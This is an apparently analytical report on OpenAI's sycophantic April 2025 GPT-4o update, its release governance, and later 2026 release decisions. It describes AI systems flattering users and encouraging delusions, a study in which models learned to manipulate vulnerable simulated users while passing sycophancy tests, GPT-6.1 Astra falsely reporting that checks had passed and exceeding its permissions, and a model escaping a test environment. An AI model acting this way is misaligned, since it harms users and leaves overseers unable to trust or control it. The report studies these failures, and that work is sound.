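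Companies already detect changes in events this rare when they have a commercial reason to look. Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot earned a Love reaction, but Han and colleagues detected a rise to 0.128%. By their calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a billion. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because it treats every prompt as independent when one person can send many.

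Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) showed in *Who's in Charge?* that a company can also count potentially harmful conversations. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them work. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe falsehoods or to let the chatbot make personal judgements and decisions for them. Severe cases of the most common type, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

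They also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The researchers could not show why, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But if the pattern holds generally, thumbs-ups would mislead anyone trying to find these cases, because users rate them more favourably than other conversations.

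Researchers had warned of something similar in November 2024, before HH. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs again. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour.

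Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change. A tester posing as a sensible person would have noticed nothing either. The users were simulated and deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. HH was much less selective, since it flattered people who had no particular weakness for flattery.

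Counting what the model writes may be simpler than looking for symptoms in users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages in the logs studied. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary conversations, but anything that common in bad cases is easy to measure. OpenAI could have compared how often HH and GG told people that their ideas were world-changing. It would then have mattered less that, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, the company was not yet searching chats for distress.

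### When should a tester's doubts outweigh a good user test?

Testers can be wrong, so the sensible response to a tester's impression depends on how often testers are right. OpenAI has published no figures on this, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers flag 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 35 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged update would therefore have a 35 in 225 chance of being faulty, or about 16%. For an update without a flag, the chance would be 15 in 775, or about 2%.

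So a flagged update is about three times as likely to be faulty as one that nobody has tested, but it is still probably fine. How much a favourable A/B test should reassure the company depends on whether users would dislike a faulty version. We can assume that users favour 80% of sound updates, and that they react the same way to flagged and unflagged updates if both are sound or both are faulty.

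| Share of faulty updates that users favour | Chance of a fault after a flag and a favourable user test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 17% |

In the top row, users usually reject faulty updates, so their approval brings the risk back below where it started. This assumption would be reasonable for a fault such as slow or garbled answers. In the middle row, users like faulty updates almost as often as sound ones, so their approval barely changes the risk. In the bottom row, they like faulty updates more often than sound ones, as they might if the fault is flattery, so their approval makes a fault slightly more likely.

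OpenAI treated the A/B test as an answer to the testers. It would have been one for most complaints, but the testers were uneasy about the model's tone, and a bad tone of this kind pleases people. OpenAI could have seen this problem without trusting its testers' taste more than its data, by asking whether the data would have looked any different if the testers were right.

A specific complaint deserves more weight than a vague one. If testers wrote "this model validates people in over-the-top language" about half of the faulty updates and only 5% of the sound ones, an update that drew this complaint would have about a 34% chance of being faulty. On these figures, the people who approved HH should have given the specific warning that employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries about twice as much weight as a vague flag, if it reached them.

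None of these probabilities is high enough to justify cancelling an update, but a company can also delay one. Suppose another week of testing, aimed at whatever bothered the testers, would catch 70% of the remaining faults. With a 15% chance of a fault, the extra week would prevent a bad release about one time in ten. The delay is justified if a bad release does more than about ten times as much damage as holding back a good update for a week. For an update that users liked and no tester flagged, the damage would have to be nearly 80 times as great. A company could therefore sensibly add the week only when its testers object.

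The delay would not have done much harm. Users would have kept GG and waited a little longer for any improvements in HH. OpenAI made about five major updates in GPT-4o's first year. If testers flagged 22.5% of them, as in the example, the rule would add roughly one week of delay a year. A bad release, however, could reach 500 million people a week. OpenAI would bear much of the burden of a delay, while users would suffer most of the harm from a model that encouraged their delusions.

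### The case for releasing HH

Given what OpenAI knew in April 2025, a short delay was the better choice, though the company had a respectable case for going ahead. Much of the best evidence that people prefer sycophantic chatbots came later, including experiments published in 2026 by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues. It would be unfair to judge OpenAI as if it had known their results.

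The basic problem was already public, however. In 2023, Sharma and other researchers had reported that human feedback can encourage models to favour agreement over accuracy. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, published five months before HH, dealt specifically with thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The company had enough information to suspect that users might like a model for the wrong reasons, even if it could not yet say how often this happened.

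OpenAI's defenders can also point out that vague flags are often wrong. In the example above, 84% of flagged updates are sound, even with fairly good testers. People who have spent weeks with one version of a model may find any new version odd, and a company that gave every tester a veto would release very little. This is a good argument against cancelling an update because of a feeling, but the cause of the feeling is still worth investigating. Since the flag is probably wrong, a few days' work can probably clear it.

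Existing sycophancy tests could have done much of that work. Naveed and Fain separated their four versions partly with sets of questions that other researchers had published in 2022 and 2023, without needing any users. On one of these sets, the version they had told to be most sycophantic agreed with people's stated views 89.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version. Such a test would not catch everything. It separated the versions less clearly when they gave feedback on people's work, and Williams and colleagues had shown that a model can behave badly with a few people without its scores changing. But HH flattered almost everyone, so a simple comparison would probably have found the fault.

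A second defence is that live use reveals faults no company can predict. OpenAI wrote in the post-mortem that real-world use helps it spot problems with things like tone and understand what matters to users. HH is a good example, since users recognised within hours a fault that OpenAI's measurements had missed.

OpenAI had already tried HH in live use, in the A/B test, and the test data did not show the fault. The public release revealed it because people could write about what bothered them, compare examples and make fun of the model. OpenAI could have got much of that benefit by asking a few thousand volunteers for written comments. Instead it expanded from a small trial to all users in two days. Public complaints are also a poor way to find harm that develops slowly.

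OpenAI's best argument may be that it reversed the decision in days. The harm from a bad update, in the calculation above, depends partly on how long people have to live with it. A mistake that a company can undo quickly is therefore less serious, and the company should need less proof before a release.

The number of people involved weakens the argument. If OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% also held in April 2025, about 350,000 of its 500 million weekly users would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, whatever the cause. The argument is also weaker because restoring the old model does not undo what someone did on the updated model's advice over the weekend, such as stopping their medication.

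The quick reversal also depended on how blatant HH's flattery was. OpenAI had no better measure of sycophancy after the release than before it, so a model with subtler flattery could have stayed in use for months. Before HH replaced it, GG had been ChatGPT's default model for four weeks, and no public outcry had forced OpenAI to withdraw it.

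## Who had the power to hold a release back?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o and when it later updated the model, its written rules left the final decision on a dangerous release to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chose. Safety staff could test a model and advise against releasing it, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. But these rules covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, not a model's personality.

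### The rules when GPT-4o came out

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the Preparedness team tested models and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. The advisory group, whose members came from across the company, judged the evidence and recommended what to do. "Leadership", which OpenAI defined as the chief executive or a person he designated, made the final decision. The board could overturn that decision and order a different one.

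The advisory group had little independence. Leaders appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year unless leaders reappointed someone. OpenAI asked the group to keep its recommendations as narrow and undisruptive as safety allowed, and described a pause as the last resort. It also said that leaders could make decisions without the group, which had no power to "filibuster" them.

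There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because somebody has to answer for a release, and a group that could stall any launch would have a lot of power without being responsible for the company's results. But leaders also set the launch dates, so they might already have committed to a date by the time they had to judge whether a model's tests were good enough.

OpenAI's rule was to release only models rated medium risk or below, but its leaders also had the final say on the ratings. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a newly trained model appears to be a "high" risk for persuasion. The advisory group's chair accepts the evidence and sends the case to the company's leaders, who agree with the rating and with a plan to reduce the risk. The board sees the papers and does not object. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model, and an outside auditor confirms that the risk is down to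 medium before the release. If the leaders had rejected the rating, only the board could have overruled them.

The example also assumes plenty of time. OpenAI dated its GPT-4o scorecard 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. If it settled the rating that day, the directors had only those five days to ask questions or change the decision.

Directors can reverse a decision only if they know about it. OpenAI promised in the framework to send them the relevant documents without waiting for them to ask. The board had apparently been left uninformed before. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), the former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and she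 works for one of his companies and has four children with him.

The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and several directors had resigned. The new board still had the formal authority to overrule him, though there is no evidence that anyone asked it to, and it would probably have hesitated to do so over the length of a test period.

No outsider could enforce the framework. In the Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said there were "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

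### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI also shared the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, a major investor that used OpenAI's models in its own products. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The board had more power than the advisory group, because a body that has to approve a release can also refuse it. Sharing the board also gave Microsoft some control over OpenAI's releases.

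Microsoft (2023) wrote in a policy paper for the same summit that the two companies set up the process in 2021. A model that reached an agreed level of capability needed a review before its first release. Staff prepared detailed records of the risks they had found and how they had measured and reduced them, sometimes with the help of outside evaluators. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of any of its products that used the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for the joint review.

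Neither company named the joint board's members or gave its threshold when describing it, so it is hard to tell which later models needed its approval. GPT-4o was at least as capable as GPT-4, so it presumably did. But the Washington Post did not mention the joint board in its account of the launch, and OpenAI had warned in 2023 that the board's role might change. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the company's safety governance and left out the joint board.

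### The Safety and Security Committee

Fifteen days after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee. The four directors originally on it were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on how to oversee decisions he was responsible for.

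That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. The listed members no longer included Altman. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. It had already looked at the safety results for o1, a new reasoning model.

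The board could already reverse decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so its formal power did not grow much. In practice, though, a few named directors now had the job of examining major releases. Company leaders were to brief them, and they were to have regular contact with safety staff. That contact matters because leaders who want to release a model may not be the best people to explain its problems. If the committee had existed in this form in April 2024, employees who wanted more time to test GPT-4o would have had an obvious place to take their complaint.

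### Why personality updates fell outside the rules

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the personality update. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left the final decision with OpenAI's leaders and now specified that this included whether to release a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The advisory group still could not hold up a decision. The board could still reverse one, and the Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process on the board's behalf.

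The update, HH, almost certainly did not need a review under these rules. The framework covered a new or updated model only if it could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A small update counted if it brought "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The advisory group decided doubtful cases, but there was little doubt about HH. Although engineers had tried to make it better at science and coding, nobody has suggested that it came close to any of these thresholds.

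Sycophancy would also have had trouble qualifying as a new category of risk. OpenAI required a category to involve severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Flattery does its damage slowly, and a company can stop it by restoring the old model. HH was less risky to release because OpenAI could easily withdraw it, but that also kept it out of the company's strictest review.

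The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion as a category, though this probably made no difference to HH. Under the old rules, a model was a "high" risk for persuasion if it could influence people as effectively as someone who could change a whole country's opinions, which is a different kind of problem from telling a user that a bad business plan is brilliant. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion partly through the Model Spec, but it had no release test for whether HH followed the Spec on sycophancy.

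The Safety and Security Committee was an unlikely backstop. Its remit was major releases, and OpenAI thought the update was fairly subtle.

That left the ordinary safety tests, which could block a launch but, as OpenAI acknowledged, mostly concerned malicious users rather than, for example, people who want an honest opinion of a business plan. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but in spring 2025 it used those tests more to track its overall progress than to block a launch, so a model could do badly on a deception test and still be released.

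The vibe check could not block a release either. OpenAI indirectly acknowledged this after withdrawing HH, when it promised to start treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

| Who | At the GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | At the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Could advise on catastrophic risk | Could advise on catastrophic risk, but HH was almost certainly out of scope |
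| Chief executive, or someone he designated | Had the final decision | Had the final decision under the framework, which did not cover personality |
| Board of directors | Could reverse the decision | Could reverse decisions under the framework |
| Safety and Security Committee | Did not exist | Could delay major releases |
| Deployment Safety Board | Approved models above an unpublished threshold, as of October 2023 | Role unclear |
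| Model Behavior team | No known part in the disputed tests | Gave an opinion that could not block the release |

### What witnesses said about an earlier release

A board with the power to refuse approval can't block a model that nobody submits to it, which may have happened to the Deployment Safety Board in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says an investigation by The New Yorker reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Windows Central noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

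Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman describes another case. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a for-profit company. On 6 May 2026, the court in Oakland, California, watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, this was true, she answered, "No."

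Murati said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. Kwon's account did not match Altman's, a difference she called "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a month before it published the first Preparedness Framework. The joint board was then one of the company's few formal checks, so skipping it would have been serious.

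Murati's account is good evidence of what Altman and Kwon told her, but weaker evidence of why they disagreed. Altman may have lied, misunderstood Kwon, or treated a casual remark as a ruling. Kwon's own account of the conversation would be the best evidence on this point.

Murati now runs a rival company, which gives her a possible reason to damage Altman. But she called her criticism "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023. According to a reporter's notes in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, she also paused for a very long time before answering "not always" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of that year.

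Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, testified that there was "no one single cause" for the decision, but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed that he had written the directors a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". He later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

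Toner's evidence is relevant to the board's power to reverse decisions because directors rely heavily on the chief executive for information, but she was describing events before November 2023. A law firm that investigated Altman's firing for the new board reached a milder conclusion, finding a fundamental breakdown in trust but nothing that required his removal, Fortune (2024) reported.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). These answers were general, and neither Bloomberg nor Ortutay and O'Brien reported a specific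 reply to Murati's account of the safety review.

Closing arguments were due on 14 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission and what they might owe if so. A verdict for either side would not settle whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review, and it would be even less informative about how he handled GPT-4o.

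Murati's account shows how much the joint board depended on individuals. By her telling, GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed because a senior executive did not take the chief executive's word and knew whom to ask. A more junior employee might have accepted that the lawyers had already decided.

### Who approved GPT-4o?

Nobody has publicly identified the person who gave final approval for GPT-4o. Under the framework, it should have been Altman or someone he had designated. He was responsible in either case, because if he delegated the decision, he chose who made it. His responsibility does not show that he personally rejected a request for more time, which so far has only been alleged in lawsuits.

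Murati's role is less clear. She helped agree on the fallback plan in April 2024, and a source told Fortune that she later refused to move the launch date. If Altman had designated her to decide, the framework allowed her to approve the launch over the objections of safety staff. If he had not, she was either passing on his decision or defending a date that the leaders had agreed on together. None of the accounts of the launch settles this. Her reported refusal is striking because she had insisted on a safety review a few months earlier.

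The Preparedness team had to report its findings, and it could ask the advisory group for an urgent review if a severe risk suddenly emerged. These provisions were of little use to employees who complained that they had too little time to find risks.

The advisory group seems mostly to have received warnings. The Preparedness team told the group that it would have limited time to study the results, and the group later recommended the ratings that made GPT-4o a medium risk. It could have advised leaders to wait until it had studied the results properly, but no account of the launch reports that it did. The group may have seen no need to, because the early results looked reassuring and the staff expected the model to pass. But the group was also new, and its members had been appointed by the leaders it would have had to oppose.

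### Who approved the April 2025 update?

Even less is publicly known about who approved the April 2025 update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing it. Neither they nor OpenAI said that he gave the final approval, and OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem only that "we decided to launch the model". Altman announced the update on X, but that does not prove he approved it.

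Turley's background helps explain which evidence would have mattered to the people around him. After working at Dropbox and Instacart, he joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. He was on the team that released ChatGPT a few months later. Tracking how often people came back to the chatbot was a proper part of his job, but it meant that the manager in charge of the update was also concerned with the figures that HH was improving.

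Turley was still responsible for those figures after HH. In October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, warning that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. We can't infer from this what Turley thought of the testers' doubts in April, but it does suggest that OpenAI would have been wise to give somebody outside the product team a say in whether those doubts were serious enough to delay a release.

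Somebody outside the team may have had a say, since "we" could mean a few product managers or could include the heads of safety and research, or Altman himself. If product managers could approve a new personality for hundreds of millions of people on their own, the obvious fault was that nobody independent had to agree. If senior safety staff also saw the testers' comments and chose to launch, another required approval would not have helped much, and the fault lay in how the company weighed the evidence. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the job titles of the people who approved HH, without naming anyone.

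### Were the objectors overruled, outweighed or powerless?

In both episodes, leaders may have overruled their safety staff, or they may have listened to advice and decided that something else mattered more. The people who objected may also have had no way to stop the release, whatever they found.

In May 2024, employees asked for more time and did not get it, so leaders overruled them on the timetable, if Fortune's source is right. But there is no evidence that the Preparedness team, the advisory group or the joint board advised against launching GPT-4o, so the claim that leaders overruled employees on the release itself is unsupported. The reports agree that the safety team had judged the model safe enough, though only on preliminary results.

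The evidence better supports the explanation that leaders heard the concern but gave more weight to the launch date. They agreed to a fallback plan and paid to have evaluators standing by, but would not postpone the launch.

A "high" rating would have barred GPT-4o's release, the advisory group could have recommended a delay, and the board could have imposed one. These powers were mostly designed for cases where tests showed that a model was dangerous, and an employee with such evidence had a clear way to take it to the top of the company. But an employee who could show only that the team had not had time to check had to rely on the goodwill of the people who had set the release date.

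In the April 2025 decision, the Model Behavior team was closer to powerless than overruled. Its job was to judge the model's tone, but it had no formal right to object. There is also no evidence that it formally recommended holding HH back. If internal messages showed that the team had asked for a delay, "overruled" would be a fairer description.

According to OpenAI, someone considered the testers' doubts and decided that the good test scores and user ratings counted for more. Whoever approved HH could have withheld it. The testers could try to persuade that person, but they could not require anyone to investigate first.

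Staff without a veto had sometimes got results at OpenAI before. In 2020, when outside developers could already build products on its models, employees argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that let people create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that OpenAI's technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. Others replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how much the staff's arguments contributed to these outcomes. That kind of persuasion takes time, and the update that HH's testers were assessing was otherwise ready to ship.

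A veto for the Model Behavior team might not have stopped HH either. According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model felt slightly off, and people with doubts that mild may be reluctant to cancel months of their colleagues' work. The right to demand a few more days of testing would have suited them better, because they could have used it without being sure they were right.

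## What did OpenAI change, and has a warning stopped a release since?

OpenAI has shelved at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, since April 2025 because of concerns researchers raised in internal testing. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and staying within a task. With HH, by contrast, the scores were good, users were happy and only some testers were uneasy. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to handle that kind of case differently.

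### The promises of May 2025

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (made-up facts), deception, reliability and personality. It said it would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped the update. It is unclear whether they would have, because OpenAI did not say how serious a doubt had to be or who would judge it. It did say that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

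OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before release is easier to check, because the company published sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It scored the model's replies in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
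| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version, which answered most everyday questions, scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In an early measurement on live conversations, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed and marked the test itself. Training on a score also carries a risk familiar from HH, that a model can learn to score well without becoming more honest. The live measurement offers some reassurance, but only if the scoring method recognises subtle flattery as well as blatant flattery.

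About a week after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI made its personality warmer because users had found it too formal. This small change of tone, made to please users, is the nearest thing to a repeat of the April 2025 update. This time OpenAI announced the change and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, although it gave no scores.

That October, OpenAI said it would also add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

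The other promises are harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that it planned "in some cases" to let volunteers try a model and comment before launch, which it called an alpha phase, but that wording makes the promise almost impossible to break. In September 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This resembled an alpha phase, but its purpose was to restrict powerful hacking abilities, and security specialists are a poor sample for finding out how a chatbot treats lonely people.

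OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in its final decisions. Outsiders can't judge whether it has without knowing what testers said about each model and what happened next. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had moved the Model Behavior team, then about 14 people, into its larger Post Training group. The move may help testers raise a problem while engineers can still fix it easily. But it also puts the people who judge a model's personality in the same group as the people who train it, which could make it harder for them to insist on a delay.

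Finally, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its announcement of the warmer GPT-5 is evidence that it kept this promise at least once. In September 2025, however, people using GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was sending some of their emotional messages to a different model. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it planned to do this with sensitive conversations, but many users didn't know it had begun until the answers changed. Nick Turley explained the system after they complained. This was not strictly a model update, so OpenAI may not have broken its promise, but it changed ChatGPT's behaviour without clear notice at the time.

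### Pressure to move faster

OpenAI made its May 2025 promises while it was shortening its safety tests. On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the personality update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, had less than a week.

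OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That fairly explains some of the reduction, since software can run thousands of questions overnight. But automation doesn't help much with dangers that people find by using a model for weeks and following up on odd behavior.

The commercial pressure continued after HH, as Turley's "Code Orange" and its target for daily users showed. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that in his memo he called for better use of user signals, the kind of data that had helped make HH sycophantic.

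This does not mean that OpenAI was about to repeat its mistake. A company can learn safely from users' ratings if it also measures flattery and gives that measurement enough weight, and by then OpenAI had a sycophancy score it could use for this. But engineers have to choose that weight again for each new model, and a target for daily users gives them a reason to favour whatever keeps people coming back.

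### How GPT-4o was finally retired

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some compared it to losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said that paying users would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI therefore restored a model that was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement on OpenAI's own test. There was a case for this because people had built habits and projects around GPT-4o, abruptly removing a chatbot can distress someone who relies on it, and those who went back were at least choosing it. But the users who most wanted the model back may have included some of those it was harming. Their demand, though sincere, was weak evidence of whether the model was good for them, and the ratings for HH had the same problem.

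In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In public it emphasised that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials in internal meetings attributed the decision to the company's difficulty in containing GPT-4o's potential for harm. Both reasons may be true, and low use would have made it easier to act on the safety concern. OpenAI removed the model family from ChatGPT for good more than nine months after withdrawing HH.

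### Two products that OpenAI delayed or dropped in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributed the decision partly to internal objections about safety and mental health. Advisers had warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach", and the age-checking system made too many mistakes.

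Of the releases OpenAI has held back, this one is the most similar to HH, because the concern was how a chatbot would affect vulnerable people in conversation. But investors had also objected, and the company was moving away from consumer experiments, so it is impossible to say whether the internal warnings would have been enough if the feature had still fitted OpenAI's plans. The objectors could also cite the error rate of the age checks, whereas HH's testers had no such figure.

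The next case was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest grade in the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. It was the first model the company had graded critical for hacking, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

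The delay alone was about three times as long as the nine days of safety testing that reporters described before the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI also used a different standard of proof, under which it could slow the release because it was unable to rule out that the model was dangerous, without having to establish that it was. A similar rule would have helped the staff who asked for more time in May 2024.

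The concern changed the date and terms of the release but did not prevent it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can deploy a model with high capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for one with critical capability it also requires safeguards during development. This leaves more to the judgment of the people who approve the release than the old limit of medium risk did.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

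OpenAI made a clearer decision a few weeks later. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse in two respects.

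One was deception, in that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. For example, a user might ask it to fix a program and check that the program still works, and the model might report that every check passed without having run them. A tester can compare such reports with the log of the model's actions and count how often the two disagree.

The other was scope authorization, OpenAI's term for whether a model does only what the user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. This behavior also leaves a record, so testers can count how often it happens.

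Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that makes a model useful can also lead it to exceed its limits.

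A user trial could easily have missed the problem, because many people would be pleased with an assistant that finished the job without stopping to ask questions, and they would rarely check whether its report was accurate. The accounts of the decision do not describe an A/B test, but a favourable result would have been poor evidence that the model was safe. Favourable A/B results were poor evidence about flattery for the same reason.

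| | April 2025 update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Concern before release | The model felt slightly off; employees later described excessive validation | The model was less honest about its actions and exceeded its permissions |
| Evidence from tests | Behaviour scores generally good, with no test for sycophancy | Poor results on alignment tests, and worse than its predecessor in two areas |
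| Evidence from users | Favourable A/B test | Not known |
| Decision | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days | OpenAI did not release it |
| Who explained the decision | An unsigned company statement | Saachi Jain, in an interview and a statement |
| Who gave the final decision | Not known | Not known |

Jain is a named executive responsible for safety, whereas OpenAI's post-mortem on HH named no such executive. But neither Zeff nor Beaumont reported that she made the decision. If OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had chosen would have made the final decision, using evidence from Jain's team. The safety team may be able to block a model itself, but nobody has said so publicly.

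The decision shows that OpenAI kept part of its May 2025 promise. In spring 2025 a model could do badly on deception tests and still be released, but by September 2026 a worse result had helped stop the release of a flagship model. Researchers raised the concern before launch, and OpenAI acted on it despite having a commercial reason to go ahead.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is a weaker test of the promise to act on testers' impressions when the numbers look good, because poor results on tests that OpenAI treated as important supported the researchers. Anyone who wanted to release the model would have had to explain those results away. With HH, the testers had to explain why good results were wrong.

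OpenAI had also become stricter shortly beforehand. In July 2026, one of its experimental models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a standard that an earlier model would not have had to meet. That would be a sign of progress, but it would also mean that OpenAI raised its standard after an accident, not because of a staff warning. The new thresholds alone do not explain the decision, because the comparison with the previous model does not depend on them.

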